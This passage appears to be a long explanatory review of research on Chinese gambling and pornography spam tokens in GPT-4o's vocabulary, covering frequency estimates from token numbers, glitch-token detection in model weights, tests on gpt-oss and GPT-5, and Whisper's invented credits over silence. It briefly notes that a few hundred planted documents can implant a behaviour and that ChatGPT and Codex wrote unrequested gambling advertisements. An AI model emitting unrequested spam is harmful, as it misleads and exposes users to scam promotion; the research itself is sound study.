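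The labels therefore describe the pages on which a phrase appears more than the phrase itself. That suits tracing spam, but the team's definition was broad and covered any token that is "undesirable, uncommon, or useless". For the other vocabularies, the researchers fine-tuned a version of GLM-4 on the human labels and gave it the top ten Google results for each token.

The table shows the polluted tokens of three or more Chinese characters in seven of the nine vocabularies.

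| Vocabulary | Polluted tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens | Largest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% | Gambling, 459 |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% | Anomalous, 106 |
| Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00% | Online games, 26 |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% | Online games, 6 (after 5 anomalous) |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 17 | 0.17% | Anomalous, 8 |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% | Online games, 1 |
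| GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0% | None |

Spam makes up a far larger share of the long Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary than in any of the others. Having more Chinese in the vocabulary does not explain the gap. The percentages imply that DeepSeek-V3 has about 10,000 long Chinese tokens, compared with about 1,660 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek's sample of training text was evidently much cleaner, or at least repeated spam phrases much less often.

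The paper's versions give different figures for the share of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens that are about pornography or gambling. Zhang and colleagues put it at more than 23% in the first version and in the abstract of the conference proceedings, and at more than 40% in a later version. The higher figure matches the census, in which adult phrases are 13.2% of the long tokens and gambling phrases 27.7%, or 40.9% together. The lower figure matches the data on which the researchers trained their detector, where 912 of 3,920 tokens, or 23.3%, are polluted. But that data includes two-character tokens, which are mostly ordinary words, and the 912 cover all five kinds of pollution, so the 23% figure is correct for the training data but was misdescribed as the share of long tokens about pornography or gambling.

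The 46.6% figure is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting totals. A screenshot of the labelling tool shows 923 tokens with three or more characters, but 773 polluted tokens would be 46.6% of about 1,660. If 923 is the right total, the polluted share is 84%. With either total, spam accounts for a very large part of the long Chinese tokens, and the count of 773 is unaffected.

Small counts in the other vocabularies deserve more caution. The 17 tokens in DeepSeek-V3 include "sex life", "play game", "of video" and 亚里士多, which is "Aristotle" without its last character. None of the 17 is a recognisable spam slogan. Gemma's single polluted token means "of game". Qwen's list includes real gambling phrases such as 大发快三, but also "online game", the name of the large video service iQiYi, and "sports lottery", which is a legal state lottery in China. Under a narrow definition of spam, the count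 would be about zero for DeepSeek and Gemma and somewhere below 48 for Qwen.

The table omits the vocabularies of Llama 3 and the Chinese model MiniCPM because their results look like a mistake. Zhang and colleagues report six polluted tokens, or 5.77%, for each model, with identical counts in every category. The lists in the appendix are also nearly identical, including a meaningless string that repeats the character for "two" four times. This much agreement suggests that someone copied one set of results over the other, although two unrelated vocabularies could share a few gambling phrases. The appendix also reports about 43,000 Chinese tokens for Llama 3, but Meta added only 28,000 tokens for all non-English languages.

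Zhang and colleagues suggest that the zero for GPT-4 may indicate a clean training corpus. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4's vocabulary has only 867 tokens with Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters, which left little room for Chinese phrases of any kind. A researcher told MIT Technology Review that the few long Chinese tokens are ordinary terms such as "life cycle". The two vocabularies probably also came from different text. Some of GPT-4o's spam tokens have low numbers, such as 北京赛车 ("Beijing racing", a lottery game), which is number 13,492. If OpenAI had built GPT-4's vocabulary from the same text, that phrase should have been among its roughly 100,000 tokens. So GPT-4's tokenizer had less Chinese spam in its training text, but perhaps only because that text contained less Chinese overall.

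### Estimating frequency from a token's number

OpenAI does not publish its training data, but the vocabulary itself holds a clue about it. BPE merges frequent pairs first and numbers the tokens in the order in which it creates them, so a low number suggests a frequent token. Zhang and colleagues turned this into an estimator. They started from Zipf's law, the observation that the frequency of a word is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, and fitted a more general curve:

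F(i) = e^a × i^b

Here i is the token's number and F(i) is its estimated frequency. The constants a and b come from corpora the researchers could read, and b is negative. If b were −1, token 100,000 would be half as frequent as token 50,000. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, log F = a + b log i, which is easier to fit.

The researchers found the constants by training tokenizers on open corpora and counting how often each token occurred. The points scatter widely around any single line, so they fitted three. The middle line has half of the points below it and is the best estimate. The outer lines, which have, for example, 1% and 99.9% of the points below them, give a range. The lines were fitted with quantile regression, which sets how heavily to penalise errors on each side of a line. For the 99.9% line, a point above the line is penalised 999 times as much as a point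 the same distance below it, so the fitted line ends up above nearly all the points.

We can also limit a phrase's possible frequency without any fitting, because a phrase can't occur more often than any of its parts. For example, 大发快三 is at most as frequent as 大发.

To estimate what share of a corpus is polluted, Zhang and colleagues weight tokens by bytes, as in their count of mC4, but use estimated frequencies instead of counted ones:

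R = Σ F(i) × S(i) over polluted tokens ÷ Σ F(i) × S(i) over all Chinese tokens

S(i) is the token's length in bytes.

The team tested whether constants fitted on one corpus also work on another. They mixed the same Chinese web pages into four open corpora, with those pages making up 10% of each mixture. They then checked whether each polluted token's true frequency fell between the outer lines fitted on a different corpus. It did more than 96% of the time for three of the corpora, but only 60–69% of the time for the fourth, Dolma. This is a lenient test, since the outer lines are far apart and all four mixtures contained the same Chinese pages.

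The test on mC4 is more informative because it gives a single number that the researchers could check. They estimated from the vocabulary alone that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted. Counting gave 2.14%, so the estimate was about 46% too high. Estimates for the separate kinds of pollution were worse. The method can therefore distinguish a corpus with 2% spam from one with 20%, but not from one with 3%.

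### The 0.5% estimate for GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-4o, using the porn actor's name as the test case. They chose it because its pieces are also tokens, so they could check four token numbers instead of one.

The first step is to calculate the token's share of the text from its number. For token number 185,946, the formula gives 0.000085% of the Chinese data, or 8.5 bytes in every 10 million.

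The second step goes from the name to the pages around it. A page that contains the name also contains a lot of other text, so such pages take up much more of the corpus than the name does. The researchers collected pages with the name from Common Crawl and measured what share of their text it makes up. They do not print this share, but their other figures imply about 0.017%, or one part in 5,900. Dividing the two gives

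0.000085% ÷ 0.017% = 0.5%

so pages that contain the name would make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese data.

The result depends heavily on the second number. If the pages in OpenAI's data mention the name twice as densely as the pages in Common Crawl, the estimate drops to 0.25%. The estimate also covers only pages that mention one person, not all the spam in GPT-4o's data. Like any evidence from a vocabulary, it directly concerns only the tokenizer's training text.

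The researchers checked the figure by trying to reproduce the token. They mixed pages with the actor's name into the Pile, an open corpus, at a ratio of 0.5%, and trained a new tokenizer on the mixture. The name became token 181,497, within 2.4% of its real number in GPT-4o. The three pieces were also close to their real numbers. Larger or smaller ratios gave clearly different results.

This check is ingenious, but it doesn't quite match the claim. The Pile is mostly English, and 0.5% of all the text in the new corpus came from such pages, whereas the claim is about 0.5% of the Chinese text. If Chinese made up a twentieth of OpenAI's corpus, 0.5% of the whole would be 10% of the Chinese part. The reproduction shows that a fairly small share of such pages is enough to create the token at about the right place in the vocabulary. It does not settle whether they made up 0.5% of OpenAI's Chinese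 data, a figure Zhang and colleagues say they cannot verify.

### Does the name appear 2.6 times as often as "hello"?

The most widely repeated finding of the paper is that the porn actor's name appears about 2.6 times as often in GPT-4o's training data as 您好 ("hello"). The two token numbers do not support it. The name is number 185,946 and 您好 is number 188,633, a difference of 1.4%. With b at −1, the curve gives

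188,633 ÷ 185,946 = 1.014

so the name would be only 1.4% more frequent than the greeting. To get a ratio of 2.6 from these two numbers, b would have to be about −67, which is nowhere near Zipf's law.

The 2.6 probably comes from weighting by length. Zhang and colleagues write that they derived the comparison from the formula for R, which multiplies each frequency by the token's length in bytes. The name has five characters (15 bytes) and 您好 has two (6 bytes), so the ratio of the lengths alone is 2.5. Multiplying that by 1.014 gives 2.54, and a somewhat steeper curve would bring it to 2.6. The name probably takes up about 2.6 times as much space in the text as the greeting and occurs about equally often.

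Equal frequency would still be odd in a corpus of everyday Chinese, but less so in one of web pages. People use 您好 to greet customers and strangers politely, while the usual greeting, 你好, is a different string. Greetings are also mainly used in conversation, much of which takes place in apps that crawlers cannot reach.

The lottery game 北京赛车, at number 13,492, is a better example of the imbalance. By the same curve, with b at −1, it would occur about 14 times as often as 您好. This ratio counts occurrences, so the length of the phrases doesn't affect it. The figure is rough because single tokens can lie far from the fitted line. It also assumes that OpenAI built the whole vocabulary in one run of merges over one corpus. Meta built Llama 3's vocabulary by adding 28,000 tokens to an existing list of 100,000, and OpenAI has not said how it built its own.

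## Were models trained on the spam, or only their tokenizers?

A vocabulary is direct evidence only about the tokenizer's training text, so outsiders have tested how OpenAI's models handle the spam tokens. Since August 2025 they have also examined the weights of gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models that anyone can download. The results suggest that some of the spam phrases appeared in these models' training data, but probably not often.

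### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI built the tokenizer from raw web text and removed the spam before training the model, so the tokens would almost never have appeared in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues instead suspect that the phrases were in the pretraining text but not in the post-training data. OpenAI may also have removed the spam pages but left the phrases in text from other sources, such as the code-sharing site GitHub, which hosts some spam and lists of banned words for content filters.

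| Explanation | Expected traces in the weights | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The developer removed the spam before training the model | Embeddings like those of tokens that never occur | The model fails on nearly all the phrases, before and after post-training |
| The model saw the spam in pretraining but not in post-training | Well-trained embeddings | The model handles the phrases before post-training and fails afterwards |
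| The model met the phrases elsewhere, for example in blocklists | Lightly trained embeddings that vary between phrases | The model recognises some phrases, mainly those common in the other source |

The explanations can overlap. If cleaning removes 99% of the spam pages, the remaining 1% could leave the same light traces as a blocklist.

### From SolidGoldMagikarp to a general method

The idea that a tokenizer can have a token for a string its model has not learned goes back to *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023). Rumbelow and Watkins were clustering the token embeddings of GPT models and looking up the token nearest the center of each cluster. The same odd strings kept turning up, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". When asked to repeat that string, ChatGPT answered "distribute".

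They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave the ones it failed to repeat to ChatGPT as a second check. That left 374 tokens. Many were pieces of words, such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website", but the researchers published a list of 141 stranger ones. They suggested that OpenAI had taken the vocabulary from scraped web pages and then trained the models on more carefully chosen text. They offered this only as a possible, partial explanation, but later evidence fits it. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), many of the 141 tokens never occur in OpenWebText, a public corpus of 9 billion tokens.

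Land and Bartolo (2024) showed in *Fishing for Magikarp* how to find such tokens from a model's weights. The input matrix holds the embeddings the model looks up when it reads tokens, and the output matrix holds the rows it uses to score each token as the possible next one. Some models use the same matrix for both.

In a model with separate matrices, an input row changes only when the model reads its token, apart from the effect of weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every training step. The row of a token that never occurs therefore stays near its small starting value or shrinks towards zero, so a low norm is a warning sign. Output rows behave differently. Every training step lowers the scores of the tokens that did not come next, which pushes the rows of all unused tokens in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens they know to be unused,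 such as reserved slots, and measure how far each token's row points away from that average:

distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here, a is the token's row, b is the average unused row, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their norms. The distance is 0 if the rows point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, if b is (3, 4), the row (6, 8) has a distance of 0 and (−4, 3) has a distance of 1. Land and Bartolo then prompt the model to repeat the 2% of tokens that look least trained. They count a token as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1%.

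OLMo v1.7 allowed a direct check of the method because its training data is public. The method's indicators tracked how often tokens actually occurred in that data, across ten orders of magnitude. In a test of every token, 191 failed, and 175 of those were among the 2% already flagged as suspicious based on the model's weights.

Models that share a tokenizer provide the best general evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's creates under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX-20B and its tokenizer were both trained on the Pile, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in the model. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and it has almost 180. GPT-2 XL has 67, while GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, has 200. SolidGoldMagikarp is among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

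A tokenizer's vocabulary can mismatch the model's training data even without any cleaning. In StarCoder2, a model for writing code, several long under-trained tokens came from a single document that repeated a string of filler text. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a developer's account of training a large model, reports that many tokens in its vocabulary of 131,072 never occurred in the training corpus, including some numerals in Indic scripts. The developers replaced about 4.7 million ordinary digits next to Indic text with native ones so that the model would learn the native numerals.

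Land and Bartolo also tested GPT-4o by asking it to repeat suspicious strings, because they couldn't inspect its weights. It failed on several that seem to come from Chinese advertisements, including 天天中彩票APP ("win the lottery every day app"). This failure would be expected under all three explanations.

### Can the models explain and repeat the phrases?

Zhang and colleagues gave ten OpenAI models two tasks. In one, the model had to explain a Chinese token, and DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the explanation matched the token's meaning. In the other, the model had to repeat the token exactly after seeing a worked example. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

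| Model | Explained normal tokens | Explained spam tokens | Repeated normal tokens | Repeated spam tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4-turbo is a natural control because its older vocabulary has no Chinese spam tokens. It splits the same phrases into several shorter tokens, which appeared in many other contexts in its training data, and it repeated every phrase. The phrases themselves are therefore not hard to copy. The newer models are also unlikely to be refusing to repeat spam, unless OpenAI made them much stricter about it. The single tokens are the most likely cause of the failures.

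GPT-4-turbo also differs from GPT-4o in its training, so a comparison within one model is better than one between the two. Yang and colleagues took 166 Chinese tokens of two to eleven characters from GPT-4o's vocabulary and asked GPT-4o to write a sentence with each. They then split the tokens into shorter words and asked again. The sentences contained the requested text 45% of the time for whole tokens and 84% for split ones. Human raters gave the lowest score to 35% of the sentences for whole tokens, but to fewer than 1% of those for split tokens.

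The split version is somewhat easier, because the model can use the words separately. For example, raters gave full marks to a GPT-4 sentence that scattered the pieces of a lottery slogan and used 天天 ("every day") as a person's name. This advantage is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

GPT-4o had the most trouble with tokens longer than six characters, but length alone is probably not the cause. *MUTANT* (2025), which presents a tokenizer for Indian languages, compared two similar small models and found far fewer tokens that looked untrained in the one with multi-word tokens than in the one with ordinary tokens.

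The explanation scores need more caution than the repetition scores because DeepSeek-V3 judges the explanations, while a program checks repetition by comparing characters. DeepSeek-V3 may reject a good explanation or accept a plausible wrong one, especially for phrases that look innocent. The five models in the table scored only 82–91% on normal tokens, and some of the missing points may be due to judging errors. GPT-4-turbo, which had no spam tokens, allows a rough correction. Its score still fell by 13.9 points on spam phrases, which suggests that the phrases are harder to explain or to grade. GPT-4o's score fell by 44.3 points. If the same difficulty accounts for 13.9 of those points, the spam tokens account for about 30.

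These scores can't distinguish between the three explanations, because all three predict that a finished model will fail on many spam tokens. The mistakes are slightly more informative. When a user asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", which is a glitch token, it answered with a Malayalam word for "people". The model had apparently learned roughly what the token meant but couldn't write it. So a model that fails to repeat a token may still have seen it in training.

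GPT-4o made a similar mistake with the slogan "WeChat official account: win the lottery every day". It explained a slang term for faking transactions on WeChat, which is wrong but close in subject. This example is weaker evidence because Yang and colleagues put the phrase in quotation marks, and a quotation mark or a missing space can change how the tokenizer splits a phrase. GPT-4o may therefore have received "WeChat" as a separate token.

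The models tend to answer one spam phrase with another, but this is also weak evidence of pretraining on spam, because GPT-3 sometimes confused glitch tokens with no obvious connection. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked it to repeat "GoldMagikarp", a piece of "SolidGoldMagikarp", one answer was about "SpaceEngineers", the name of a video game. A model may confuse tokens it was barely trained on, even if they never appeared together.

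The results for normal tokens count against the idea that absence from post-training is enough to cause the failures. Post-training uses much less text than pretraining, so it probably lacks many ordinary but uncommon Chinese phrases too, yet GPT-4o repeated 96% of the normal tokens. Post-training also doesn't necessarily change what a model has learned about a token. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, compared Google's Gemma-2-2B before and after post-training and found its output matrix almost unchanged. The matrix of a small Qwen model changed more, so the effect of post-training evidently varies between developers.

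### What the weights of gpt-oss show

The gpt-oss models use GPT-4o's vocabulary plus some extra tokens for formatting conversations, for a total of 201,088 tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the training data as trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI filtered the data for harmful content, especially dangerous biological knowledge, but the card does not name the data's sources or mention spam.

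In gpt-oss's input matrix, about 936 tokens have norms near 2. Almost all are reserved slots or bytes that seem never to have appeared in training, so a norm near 2 probably indicates an unused row. The spam tokens are not in this group, and several have norms among the highest of any tokens outside the basic Latin character set. For example, 这里只有精品 ("only fine things here"), a phrase from porn sites, has a norm of 212.4, and 天天好彩票 ("good lottery every day") has 206.6, compared with 243.7 for the common English token "code".

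This is strong evidence against the strictest version of the cleaning explanation, in which the model was never trained on the phrases. The argument only works if the input and output matrices are separate, because otherwise every training step would also change the rows of unused tokens. The model card shows that they are separate, since it lists 1.16 billion parameters for the two together and one matrix has 201,088 × 2,880, or about 579 million.

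But a high norm doesn't mean that a phrase was common. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, compared norms with estimated token frequencies in four open models, which did not include gpt-oss. Norms rose with frequency only up to a point, which differed from model to model. Even below that point, they indicated frequency only to the nearest order of magnitude. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* notes that many GPT-2 tokens with large norms are rare, and that some of them are glitch tokens.

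The output matrix of gpt-oss-120b suggests that the spam phrases were rare in the training data. Miyashita scored each token by adding up how far its row extends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The average score was 9.95. Unused reserved slots scored about 0.63, and a cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery phrases scored about 0.87. A row can't be longer than its score, so the rows for these phrases are very short.

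The findings from the two matrices can be reconciled if the phrases appeared a few times in the pretraining data. In pretraining, nearly every token serves as both an input and a prediction target. A few occurrences might move the input row far from its starting point without building up the output row. This inference is untested. Miyashita did not compare the scores with real token counts, and the model card doesn't give the training settings that determine how far a few occurrences would move a row.

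### What recognising a phrase proves

A test in September 2025 looked for the same traces in the answers of GPT-5, its mini and nano versions, and the two gpt-oss models. It used the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest input norms in gpt-oss, most of which were spam. Each model had four attempts to translate each token into English and name its language. Anthropic's Claude 4, used as a control, translated the same phrases correctly every time.

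Of the 49 entries in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. For gpt-oss-120b, the counts were 10 and 26. One lottery phrase appears twice, and GPT-5 translated it correctly at least twice in one entry and never in the other, so small differences between phrases mean little.

This uneven pattern fits light exposure better than either no exposure or heavy exposure. A correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred in training, because the model receives the phrase as a single number. It can't infer the meaning from the characters, so something in training must have connected that number to a meaning.

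A model can make that connection from very little text, because it can infer what a token means from the tokens around it. If 毛片免费观看 ("watch porn films free") occurs a few times among other pornographic terms, the model can learn what kind of phrase it is without training on a spam page. The source could be a blocklist, or even a list of GPT-4o's own spam tokens. Such lists appeared on GitHub in May 2024, and the gpt-oss models have a knowledge cutoff of June 2024. A correct translation also doesn't show how often the phrase appeared in training, or at which stage.

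A failed translation is just as hard to interpret. The phrase may have appeared too rarely in the training data for the model to learn it, or it may not have a clear meaning. For example, GPT-5 never translated 天天中彩票能 correctly, but that token stops mid-sentence ("winning the lottery every day can").

The models did better on phrases that had more search hits on GitHub. The rank correlation was 0.448, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. GitHub hits therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in the rankings (0.448² ≈ 0.2). Phrases that are common on GitHub are probably common elsewhere too, so the correlation is compatible with GitHub as a source but is weak evidence for it. Comparing the models' performance with how often the phrases occur in Common Crawl would be a useful check.

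One commentator thought that OpenAI had carelessly built the tokenizer before cleaning its data. The commentator argued that if OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on so much Chinese spam, people would have seen more of it in the output, especially researchers who trick models into reciting their training data. A sceptic objected that the study of such tricks dated from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o, when OpenAI's models still had the older vocabulary. The reply was that the tricks probably still worked, so somebody should have noticed the spam. The sceptic doubted that many people who read Chinese were looking, partly because access to the models was restricted.

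The sceptic also suggested, as devil's advocate, that glitch tokens might be useful because a model that learns to ignore them could still learn from the honest text on a page full of spam. Nobody in the exchange offered a test of this idea. The argument from silence has since become weaker, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex have written Chinese gambling advertisements that users had not asked for.

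### An experiment that would decide the matter

OpenAI could answer this question for its own models by counting how often each spam token occurs in the text used at each stage of training. *Reversible Foundations* recommends counting every token this way before training begins. Outsiders would need a model with public training data and a public tokenizer whose vocabulary includes spam. OLMo's data is public, but its tokenizer was trained on the Pile, which is mostly English, so it has few Chinese slogans to test. BLOOM's corpus is open, but none of its polluted Chinese tokens are about gambling and only eight are pornographic.

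Researchers could instead pretrain three small models, using one tokenizer built from spam-heavy Chinese web text. The first model would learn from the same text, the second from that text without the spam pages, and the third from the cleaned text with some blocklists added. Two copies of each model would then go through post-training, one with the spam phrases and one without. The researchers would run the explain-and-repeat tests before and after post-training, and examine both matrices. A few dummy tokens that never occur, like those in *MUTANT*, would show what an untrained row looks like.

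Zhang and colleagues' mechanism would be correct if the model trained on all the spam repeated the phrases before post-training and afterwards failed only in the version post-trained without them. If it repeated them throughout, their absence from post-training would not be enough to cause the failures, and their scarcity in pretraining would be the more likely cause. The model with the blocklists would show whether a few mentions can produce what outsiders see in gpt-oss, where the spam tokens have long input rows and short output rows, and the model only sometimes gets their meanings right.

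Experiments on small models could show which mechanisms are possible, though not which one operated at OpenAI. They would need only modest computing power. *From Where Words Come* (2026), a study of tokenizers for code, trained each model on 15.7 billion tokens with two graphics processors and then applied Land and Bartolo's tests. The same procedure would work for studying spam, with a Chinese corpus and a vocabulary full of lottery slogans.

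## Do models learn associations from words that spam places together?

Language models learn which words tend to follow which, so a model that trains on enough spam will learn to associate the words in a spam list. It is less clear whether those associations also affect its answers to ordinary requests. Experiments with artificial text show that junk can reduce the knowledge a small model stores, and that a few hundred planted documents can implant a behaviour, but the evidence about promotional text from the real web comes from observing finished models.

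### How a keyword list becomes an association

In pretraining, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If it gave the actual next token probability p, its penalty is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, regardless of why one word follows another.

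Suppose "insulin" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus. In 900 cases it is in ordinary text, and "casino" never comes next. The other 100 cases are in lists of popular search terms on spam pages, and "casino" comes next in 50 of them. A model that could see only the word "insulin" would learn

P(casino | insulin) = 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5%

which is a link between two words that have nothing to do with each other. A model that could also see the earlier words on the page would learn two separate probabilities:

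P(casino | insulin, keyword list) = 50 ÷ 100 = 50%

P(casino | insulin, ordinary text) = 0 ÷ 900 = 0%

Training favours the second model. If we count only whether the next word is "casino", its average penalty is about 0.07, compared with 0.20 for the model that always predicts 5%. Language models can see thousands of earlier tokens, so they can learn the spam association without using it in a long question about diabetes, where they have plenty of evidence that the text is ordinary.

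A short prompt gives less evidence. If the prompt is just "insulin", even the better model has to average over both kinds of page, and it gives 5% again.

A lottery name is different because it is itself evidence of spam. Suppose 990 of its 1,000 occurrences are on spam pages, and another gambling phrase comes next in 60% of those. Given only the name, the probability that another gambling phrase comes next is at least 0.99 × 0.6, or about 59%. So even a model that distinguishes spam from ordinary text perfectly should continue a spam phrase with more spam.

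The arithmetic is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' suggested explanation for why GPT models answer one spam phrase with another. A stronger test than their single news page would be to check whether the phrases GPT-4o gives in reply follow the prompted phrase in web text more often than other, equally common spam phrases do.

### Co-occurrence in real training data

Several studies have compared what models produce with word counts from real corpora. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examines stereotypes, such as links between a social group and a trait. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

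PMI = log [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))]

If "insulin" is on 1% of pages and "casino" is on 2%, we would expect 0.02% of pages to contain both by chance. If 0.1% actually do, that is 5 times the expected share, and the PMI is the logarithm of 5.

The models in the study acquired most of their bias very early in pretraining, around when their scores on general language tests began to level off. The researchers conjecture that stereotypes are just frequent co-occurrences, which a model learns the same way it learns the rest of the language. They found that a comparison with the models' own training corpora was consistent with this. If they are right, a model probably learns the associations in spam at about the same stage, although the study did not look at spam.

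*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) examined factual errors in four open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. The models completed sentences such as "Bell Labs is owned by", and the researchers counted how many documents in the Pile contained both the subject and each possible answer. The largest model, GPT-J, answered Google, which appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents. The right answer, Nokia, appears with it in 1,744. In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right one did.

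This is a correlation, since Kang and Choi did not alter the training data. The 38% also leaves most of the errors unexplained. The share rises to 95% for facts whose right answer hardly ever appears with the subject, but this is partly arithmetic, because almost any other answer then appears with the subject more often. Stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning the models on facts, which improved accuracy overall but left the facts that were rare in the Pile as the hardest, even when they were in the fine-tuning data.

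Fine-tuning can also create such associations. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu) found that models struggle to learn new facts from a few example texts because they tend to learn which words occur together instead of the facts themselves.

### A cryptocurrency fragment in GPT-2

A small demonstration with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, shows this kind of association affecting the completion of an ordinary sentence. A forum user inserted odd tokens into the prompt "Paris is the capital of" and let the model continue. One token was "ertodd", which the user described as cryptocurrency spam. The user posted three continuations. In one, Paris was the most popular place to invest in cryptocurrencies, followed by an offer of help to new investors. In another, the computer scientists behind Bitcoin had founded the city. The third stayed on the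 subject of cities.

Other tokens had less effect. With a long string of garbled characters in the same place, GPT-2 kept writing about cities and countries. An even longer version of that string occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, but always on pages from archive.org, and it gives little information about the topic of normal text. With the symbol ⓘ, which the user linked to geology archives, both continuations shown mentioned mines.

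The user thinks GPT-2 learns to give little weight to tokens that don't help it predict normal English, such as usernames and encoding errors. The fragment "ertodd" has a stronger effect because it strongly predicts the words that follow and also fits into normal English sentences. This agrees with the worked example, where a lottery name is strong evidence about what comes next.

The demonstration is weak evidence of how often this happens because it gives only a few continuations and no count. GPT-2's continuations were also erratic without any inserted token. One gave Paris a population of about 3,500, though none mentioned cryptocurrency. The source of the link is also uncertain. The fragment ends the name of Peter Todd, a well-known Bitcoin developer, so GPT-2 may have learned the link partly from genuine discussions of Bitcoin.

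### Subtitle credits and channel promotions over silence

Speech recognisers provide far more data. Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, has one component that encodes the audio and another that writes the transcript one token at a time, like a language model. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper 301,317 clips of silence, noise and everyday sounds. None of the clips were supposed to contain speech, but Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of them.

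"Thanks for watching" made up 10.3% of the invented transcripts, or about 12,500 clips. A credit to the Amara.org subtitling community made up 0.46%, and "hello everyone welcome to my channel" made up 0.02%, or about 24 clips. Barański and colleagues conclude that Whisper's training on video transcriptions is a major cause. The most common invented transcript was "thank you", at 24.8%, so most of the invented text was not promotional.

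The sounds do not explain the phrases. When the researchers cut or extended a clip, Whisper usually wrote something different than it had for the original. Zolkepli (2026) explains in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* that when the audio contains little evidence of speech, the language model determines the output and produces text it has learned to predict. The stock phrases differ by language. For example, Whisper often writes "to be continued" in Russian and "thank you for watching" in Malay.

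Zolkepli also ran the same version of Whisper on 4,421 real recordings without any voice. The model produced text for nearly all of them, and 53.6% of the outputs exactly matched an entry in a list of 40,891 known stock phrases. The share was about 20% for clips from the same source that contained speech. Invented text is much rarer in recordings of people talking. A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which Zolkepli cites, found wholly invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcripts from more than 13,000 clips.

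The credits can also appear in transcripts of real conversations. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports a German "subtitles by" line at the end of one of 16 transcribed conversations, where a video would have its credits. Some newer models also invent speech, though perhaps not all. *MECAT* (2025) shows how several audio models described two silent clips. One model reported a man saying "Thank you", and others invented different sentences, while Google's Gemini 2.5 models correctly reported no speech.

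These phrases are not web spam, because a subtitle credit has a meaning and a proper place, often at the end of a video while nobody is speaking. Whisper seems to have learned a real pattern and applied it too widely. The case still shows that a model can output promotional text from the web in response to an unrelated input, and that the risk is greatest when the input contains little information.

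Zolkepli's attempts to fix the problem also test whether a model needs evidence to tell two contexts apart. He fine-tuned Whisper in 33 pairs of runs. One run in each pair used about 36,000 clips, 77% of which had no speech and were paired with an empty transcript. The other run added 22,845 clips in which a synthetic voice spoke the stock phrases. Adding these clips reduced the invented words on real voiceless recordings in 31 of the 33 pairs, and in 32 pairs Whisper recognised more of the phrases when someone spoke them. In one of the better pairs, the share of voiceless clips with invented words fell from 97.9% to 61.1%, and the share of spoken phrases that Whisper recognised rose from 58.5% to 81.0%.

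Whisper therefore separated the right and wrong uses of a phrase better when its training included both. The added clips also reduced the share of speechless clips from 77% to 47%, so the phrases were not the only difference between the runs. Zolkepli regards that change as part of how the method works. Another developer fine-tuned Whisper with speechless audio but without the matching spoken phrases. That model learned to write less in general, producing words for only 16.7% of silent clips but recovering only 41.1% of spoken phrases.

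### Junk text and source labels

Researchers have also deliberately added junk to training text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small GPT-2-type models on invented biographies with facts such as each person's birthday and employer, then estimated how much of this information each model had stored. When each fact appeared 100 times in training text without any junk, the models could store about one bit per parameter.

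In the next runs, seven of every eight training tokens were junk. In most of these runs, the junk was biographies of 100 million other people, so each person appeared rarely or never in training. In other runs, it was repeated biographies of only 1,000 people. The losses in the table are relative to training without junk, with 100 appearances of each useful fact.

| Junk in seven eighths of the tokens | Appearances of each useful fact | Loss of useful knowledge |
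|---|---|---|
| 100 million people | 100 | Up to 20-fold |
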